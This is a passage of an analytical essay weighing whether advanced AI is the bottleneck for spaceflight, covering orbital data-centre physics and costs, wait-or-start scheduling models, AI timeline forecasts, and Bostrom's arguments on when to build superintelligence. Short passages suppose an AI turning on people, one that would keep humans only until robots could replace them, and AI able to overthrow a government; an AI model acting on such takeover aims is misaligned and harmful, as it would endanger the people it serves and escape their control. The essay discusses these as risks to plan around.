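Musk's target of 10,000 launches a year would be enough if each Starship carried 67 satellites. If a Starship can carry 100 tonnes, each satellite could weigh no more than 1.5 tonnes. One of Nvidia's large AI cabinets, designed for use on the ground, draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs nearly 1.4 tonnes. Engineers could remove much of that weight, but a satellite also needs solar panels, radiators, thrusters and antennas. The target is therefore very demanding even if the rocket works perfectly.

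The figures in the right-hand column are more encouraging. Two gigawatts of computing a year would be on the scale of the largest data centres on Earth. AI could become one of SpaceX's main customers even if SpaceX never reaches 100 gigawatts.

#### Heat and worn-out chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Data centres on Earth carry the heat away with air or water, but a satellite can only radiate it. A surface at absolute temperature T gives off:

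heat per square metre = 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴ watts

The 0.9 is a typical value for a good radiating surface. At 300 kelvin (27°C), a flat panel radiates 413 watts per square metre from one side, or 827 from both. Shedding 150 kilowatts would take about 180 square metres of panel, and somewhat more because the panel also absorbs heat from the Sun and the Earth. That would fit easily on a satellite 75 metres long. But at five kilograms per square metre it would weigh 0.9 tonnes, more than half of the 1.5 tonnes available. A radiator at 350 kelvin would need only 54% of the area, so chips that tolerate more heat would allow a much lighter one. The need to shed heat makes the satellite heavier, but no law of physics rules out the plan.

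Chips also fail and go out of date. On the ground, a technician can replace a dead processor in minutes, and an owner who upgrades to better chips can keep the building and its power supply. A chip that fails in orbit is usually not replaced. If 5% failed each year, 77% would still work after five years (0.95⁵). By then a new chip might do several times as much computing with the same electricity, but to upgrade, the owner would have to discard the solar panels and radiators along with the old chips.

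If each satellite lasts five years, keeping a million in orbit would take 200,000 replacements a year, or 2,000 launches carrying 100 satellites each. That is about 14 times as many launches as regulators have approved.

#### The competition on the ground

Data centres on Earth are the obvious substitute for orbital ones, and their advantage depends on the price of launch. At 1.5 tonnes per satellite, one gigawatt of orbital computing weighs 10,000 tonnes. Launching it would cost $15 billion at $1,500 a kilogram, the low end of what SpaceX expected in 2012 to charge for its Falcon Heavy rocket, and $2 billion at $200 a kilogram.

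One gigawatt of electricity for five years costs about $2.6 billion at six cents a kilowatt-hour. Launch at $200 a kilogram could therefore cost less than the electricity it saves, while launch at $1,500 would cost nearly six times as much as that electricity. The comparison leaves out the radiators and panels, which make orbit less attractive, and the years a developer may wait for a grid connection on Earth, which make it more attractive. The main reason to go to orbit disappears if companies build power stations on Earth fast enough.

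#### Does AI demand improve the rockets?

Launch orders from AI developers could improve rockets, as car makers' orders improved batteries. Musk presented his plans for Starship in 2016, years before the present AI boom, and aimed them at Mars, so these orders did not create the rocket. But AI developers could still pay for a launch rate that no other customer needs. The direction test would compare the fall in Starship's launch prices before and after large orders to launch data centres. It would also compare Starship with rockets that got no such orders. Starlink complicates the test because SpaceX also wants 100,000 of its new internet satellites, which alone would justify a great many launches.

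Unlike the motor company that waits for someone to build a robot, SpaceX can be the first customer for its own orbital data centres, because it develops AI and runs the Colossus 2 data centre. But selling to itself removes a useful check, since an outside buyer would compare the price with that of a data centre in Texas.

### How much each activity depends on AI

| Activity | Part that advanced AI plays | What holds the activity back now |
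|---|---|---|
| Cheap launch | accelerator | quick reuse of both stages |
| Trips to the Moon and Mars | accelerator | refuelling in orbit |
| A settlement on Mars | accelerator, and more important for a small crew | landing heavy cargo, life support, health and money |
| A small industry on the Moon | accelerator | tested machines for refining and manufacturing |
| Rapid growth beyond the Moon | prerequisite for robots to work alone, though perhaps not advanced AI | the lunar industry it would grow from |
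| Probes to other galaxies | prerequisite, almost by definition | nearly everything |
| Data centres in orbit | source of demand | launch rate and price, then satellite weight and chip life |

AI is not clearly the bottleneck for any space activity that people could begin in the next few years. Better AI would help with all of them, but even with the best AI in the world, SpaceX would still have to catch, inspect and relaunch the same rocket many times before anyone trusted it. This could change if AI became good enough to design refineries or life support that worked almost the first time. Development might then take far fewer trials, and factories and launch sites would become the bottleneck.

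For industry far from Earth, how capable the AI is matters more than whether there is any. A digger on an asteroid must recognise a jam, try something else and learn from the result, but it does not have to prove theorems. A much more reliable version of a specialised model such as π0.7, running on robots with better hands, might be enough for routine work, with people or stronger AI on Earth sending new plans every few hours. Advanced AI would become hard to replace only when the machines met unforeseen problems that could not wait for a new plan.

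AI might contribute most to settling Mars as a side effect of its demand for electricity. If that demand led AI developers to put data centres in orbit and pay for a Starship launch every day, their spending would make the rockets cheap and reliable. At that launch rate, the tankers needed for a Mars ship could all fly within a fortnight. Settlers would benefit even if AI had no part in designing the ship.

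## Whether a bottleneck in AI means working on AI first

Maureen Dowd's 2017 Vanity Fair article, *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse*, describes a conversation between Musk and Demis Hassabis when Hassabis visited Musk's rocket factory in 2012. Musk said that settling other planets was the most important project in the world. Hassabis replied that the most important project was his own, building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In Dowd's account, Musk answered that people would need a refuge on Mars if AI turned on them, and Hassabis said that the AI would follow them there.

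In other accounts, Musk did not answer so quickly. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), he sat silent for almost a minute before deciding that Hassabis might be right about the danger. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) reports that he hadn't thought of this danger before. He soon invested $5 million in DeepMind, partly to monitor the company.

Even if Hassabis was right that better AI would speed up rockets more than anything else, Musk could still have been right to keep building them. SpaceX has since landed and reused boosters without advanced AI. A bottleneck in AI is therefore not enough reason to work on AI first. That choice also depends on what people could get done before AI arrives, and how much sooner it would arrive if they worked on it instead.

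### When waiting pays

Space enthusiasts have a formal version of this problem. If ships keep getting faster, a crew that leaves for another star today may find on arrival that a later ship has overtaken it. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an incentive trap, because every generation has a reason to leave the journey to the next one. He showed that the wait has a best length:

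years until arrival = w + T × 2^(−w/D)

Here w is the number of years the crew waits, T is how long the trip would take if they left today, and D is the number of years it takes for ships' speed to double.

Kennedy's example is a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. With growth of 1.4% a year, the best plan is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145, according to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). Those figures imply that ship speed doubles about once a century and that a crew leaving now would travel for roughly 11,600 years. The table uses the same doubling rate for other departure dates.

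| Departure | Length of trip | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| now | 11,600 years | year 11,600 |
| year 300 | 1,460 years | year 1,760 |
| year 500 | 370 years | year 870 |
| year 635 | 145 years | year 780 |
| year 800 | 46 years | year 846 |
| year 1,000 | 12 years | year 1,012 |

At this rate of progress, waiting a year shortens the trip by about 0.7%. That saves more than a year only if the trip would take more than about 145 years, so a crew should leave once the trip takes less than that. If speeds doubled every 15 years, the threshold would fall to about 22 years. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) describes later work by a scientist named Heller, who calculated the speed above which waiting for a faster ship is no longer worthwhile.

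Five astronomers at the University of Arizona had already applied the same reasoning to computers. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) assumes that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, any calculation that would take less than 26 months on current computers should start at once. For one that would take 41.2 months, it is best to wait a year and then buy a faster computer, which finishes the job in 26 months. The result arrives about three months sooner than if the calculation had started immediately.

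Both calculations assume steady progress. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the calculation for computers and warns that Moore's law, the name for this regular doubling, is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. People who wait for advanced AI are usually hoping for a sudden jump, which Kennedy thought was a bad reason to wait. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, he argues that a discovery in one field is unlikely to change the overall rate of growth much by itself. Supporters of the AI-first view think AI is the exception, so they would reject Kennedy's advice, but they also can't use his formula, because it assumes steady progress.

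A more important difference is that most research projects can begin with the tools they have and adopt AI when it arrives, while a starship crew can't change engines halfway and the astronomers spend their whole budget on one computer.

### A project that can start without AI

Suppose a project needs 20 years of work, and AI will arrive in five years and make the work five times as fast. A team that waits for AI will then need four years to do the work, so it will finish after nine years. A team that starts now will have 15 years of work left when AI arrives and will need three years to do it, so it will finish after eight.

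Starting early gains only one year here, because five years of work by hand gets as much done as one year of work with AI. If AI made the work 50 times as fast, starting early would gain about five weeks.

The result changes if AI can speed up only half the work, as Amdahl's law would suggest. For example, if design takes ten of the 20 years, and wear trials and building test sites take the other ten, AI can speed up only the design.

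| Plan | Work left when AI arrives in year 5 | Time to finish it | Project ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for AI | 10 years slow, 10 fast | 10 + 2 | year 17 |
| Start now with the work AI can speed up | 10 slow, 5 fast | 10 + 1 | year 16 |
| Start now with an even mix | 7.5 slow, 7.5 fast | 7.5 + 1.5 | year 14 |
| Start now with the work AI can't speed up | 5 slow, 10 fast | 5 + 2 | year 12 |

AI makes "fast" work go five times as fast but doesn't speed up "slow" work. The team that does the slow work first finishes five years before the team that waits.

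Even if AI is the bottleneck for half of a project, the best use of the next five years could still be to work on the other half. Biologists did something like this unintentionally when they determined the protein structures that AlphaFold was later trained on.

A real team may not be able to choose the order of its work. For example, engineers can't test a motor for wear before it has been designed, but they can still measure how materials behave in lunar dust, apply for permits, or build a test stand that will suit many motors.

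### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

The example assumed that AI arrives in five years, but current forecasts range from one year to much longer. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to overtake human AI researchers in 2027. They changed their minds mainly because of a report from METR, which estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an effect that large by November at under 4%.

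In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published by Patel (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gives a later median date for full automation, 2040. He also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He doubts there is enough evidence to expect AI to keep improving itself for long with a fixed supply of computing power and data.

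The two dates give a useful but inexact range for when AI could speed up work on motors. An AI that excels at AI research in 2027 might not speed up that work until later, and AI could speed up a great deal of design before 2040 without automating everything. For a project starting at the end of 2026, the dates imply a wait of about one year or about 14 years.

| AI arrives after | All work can speed up: wait | All work can speed up: start now | Half can: wait | Half can: start now, even mix | Half can: start now, slow work first |
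|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | year 5 | year 4.8 | year 13 | year 12.4 | year 12 |
| 5 years | year 9 | year 8 | year 17 | year 14 | year 12 |
| 14 years | year 18 | year 15.2 | year 26 | year 17.6 | year 15.2 |
| more than 20 years | after year 24 | year 20 | after year 32 | year 20 | year 20 |

If AI can speed up all the work and is a year away, waiting for it delays the team by about ten weeks, and most people would choose to wait. If Erdil's date is right and half the work stays slow even with AI, waiting delays the team by nearly 11 years.

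The last column hardly depends on when AI arrives. A team that starts with the slow work finishes in year 12 whether AI arrives after one year or ten, because the slow work takes ten years. The team needs to know which tasks AI will speed up, but not when AI will arrive.

That is fortunate, because forecasts for advanced AI keep changing. In April 2025 Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu talked to Patel about general AI taking another three decades. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group had brought its forecasts forward again. A five-year plan that relied on any one of these dates would have needed rewriting within months.

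### Cost, crowding and insurance

Finishing as early as possible is not always worth the cost. Suppose the team costs $10 million a year and AI is free. If AI arrives in five years and can speed up all the work, the team that waits for it works for four years and spends $40 million. The team that starts now works for eight years and spends $80 million, so finishing one year sooner costs another $40 million.

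When half the work is slow, the team that waits and the team that does the slow work first both work for 12 years and spend $120 million. The second team finishes five years earlier, and its only extra cost is interest on the money it spends sooner.

Early work can also turn out to be useless. *The Tunnel*, a novel by Bernhard Kellermann, describes a railway tunnel under the Atlantic that takes 24 years to dig. The train crosses in 24 hours instead of a week by ship, but by then aircraft make the journey in less than a day and nobody wants the train (Centauri Dreams' *A Radium Age Take on the 'Wait Equation'* (2022)). Engineers who only compared successive tunnelling machines would not have foreseen this. Similarly, AI might find a design that makes a wear trial pointless, rather than speed up the trial. This is a reason to begin with slow work that would be useful for many designs.

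The comparison so far assumes that the waiting team is idle. Under the priority claim, the team should work on AI while it waits, which could make waiting the better choice if it brought AI forward by enough. If AI can speed up all the work, the team would have to bring AI forward by a year to do as well as it would by starting now. If half the work is slow, it would have to bring AI forward by the full five years, so that AI arrived today.

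How much difference one team makes depends on how many people already work in the field. If 10,000 people are working on AI and will need five years, adding 100 engineers would bring it about 18 days sooner, assuming progress rises in proportion to the number of people. If the same 100 engineers instead joined 200 people on a ten-year project to build a lunar refinery, they would finish it more than three years sooner. Both figures overstate the gain, since people duplicate one another's work and some tests can't start until others finish, but the gap between them is large.

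Supporters of working on AI first can fairly reply that the 18 days would apply to every technology for which AI is the bottleneck. With these numbers, the engineers would do more good by working on AI only if it were the bottleneck for nearly 70 technologies as valuable as the refinery. There may well be that many, but the evidence on rockets suggests that some popular candidates shouldn't be counted because AI isn't their bottleneck.

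The engineers might also be bad at AI research. Money moves between fields more easily than skills do, and a team that breaks up for five years may not re-form. But some resources are useful for both AI and other technologies. In 2023 Isaacson noted that Tesla was receiving 160 billion frames of video a day from its cars, which could help train AI to control robots. Musk told him that he had "only so many brain cycles and hours in the day", then decided to work on both launching Starship and starting an AI company.

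Finally, working on other routes is insurance in case AI is late. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or not for decades, and a project would take 20 years without it. If a team waits five years for AI and it doesn't arrive, the team will finish in year 25 instead of year 20. Starting now can waste money, but in this example it never delays the project.

AI could also be late because people decide to delay it. Lifland and colleagues are among those calling for a slowdown. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He says in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that otherwise there is a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Anyone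 who hopes AI is delayed has a reason to fund work on robots, medicine and energy that doesn't depend on AI arriving soon.

### Which technology is safest to have first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a separate argument about the order in which technologies are developed, and it would matter even if AI were not a bottleneck. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argues that nobody can reliably stop a technology that is feasible and profitable, but that people can affect how fast different technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which he calls differential technological development.

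Bostrom's main example is nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build things atom by atom. Someone could use it to make tiny robots that copy themselves and destroy the living world. Bostrom thought that superintelligent AI would shorten the dangerous period between the first such robots and a defence against them, and that having nanotechnology first would do little to make AI safer. He wanted superintelligence early because people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway.

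Hassabis's remark about Mars has the same structure. A settlement there might save some people from a war or an asteroid, but it would offer little protection from an AI that could follow them. Robots may be a harder case, because an AI that wanted to get rid of people would still need them to run its power stations until it had enough robots to replace them. That is a reason for people to learn to control advanced AI before they build millions of robots.

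Bostrom's argument can also favour later AI. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks, which last as long as the world stays dangerous (such as the risk of an asteroid strike), from step risks, which come from making a change (such as switching on the first superintelligence). According to the reading-group discussion *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it, so he did not welcome faster progress in hardware, which would bring AI sooner. Kenzi Amodei replied there that the "Great Filter", whatever explains why we see no alien civilisations, gives some reason to doubt that judgment.

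Whether to delay superintelligence for safety research depends on how large other risks are. Suppose creating superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and each year of safety research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. If other dangers carry a 0.5% risk a year, the best plan is to wait about 16 years, which raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 84%. If other dangers carry a 2% risk a year, waiting even one year slightly lowers that chance, so it is better to create superintelligence immediately. Nobody knows these risks well enough to rule out either answer.

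In 2026 Bostrom considered timing only from the point of view of people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and give them about 1,400. Creating it now would lengthen the average life if:

(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

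A launch date can lengthen the average life without being the best date, and Bostrom often finds that some delay would be better still. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use.

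The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who at 58 is among the people whose lives Bostrom counts, calls such support for faster AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says in a post introducing the paper that it leaves out other important factors, including the aim of reducing the risk to humanity's whole future. He notes in the paper that very long delays can be best for someone who gives full weight to future generations. So people who agree about every probability can still disagree about whether AI should come sooner or later, because they give different weight to future generations.

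### Can anyone choose the order?

Bostrom's 2026 paper also contains an objection to much of this debate. He thinks it is hard to change when advanced AI becomes available, because that depends on technical difficulty and on competition between companies and between countries. A pause after that date may be easier to choose. If he is right, a government would gain very little time by moving its rocket engineers into AI and would cause little delay by cutting its AI budget.

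The timing of a pause also matters, and Erdil thinks it is too early for one. If governments stopped AI research but chips kept improving, many more groups could build powerful AI when the pause ended. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Technologies that advance together are even harder to put in a chosen order. A government that wanted rockets before superintelligence might subsidise Starship, but cheaper launches might then let AI developers put data centres in orbit. A government that wanted AI before robots would have to stop companies from using better AI to control the robots they already sell. Bostrom's advice is easiest to follow for work that has few other uses, such as a vaccine or a method for checking whether an AI system is safe.
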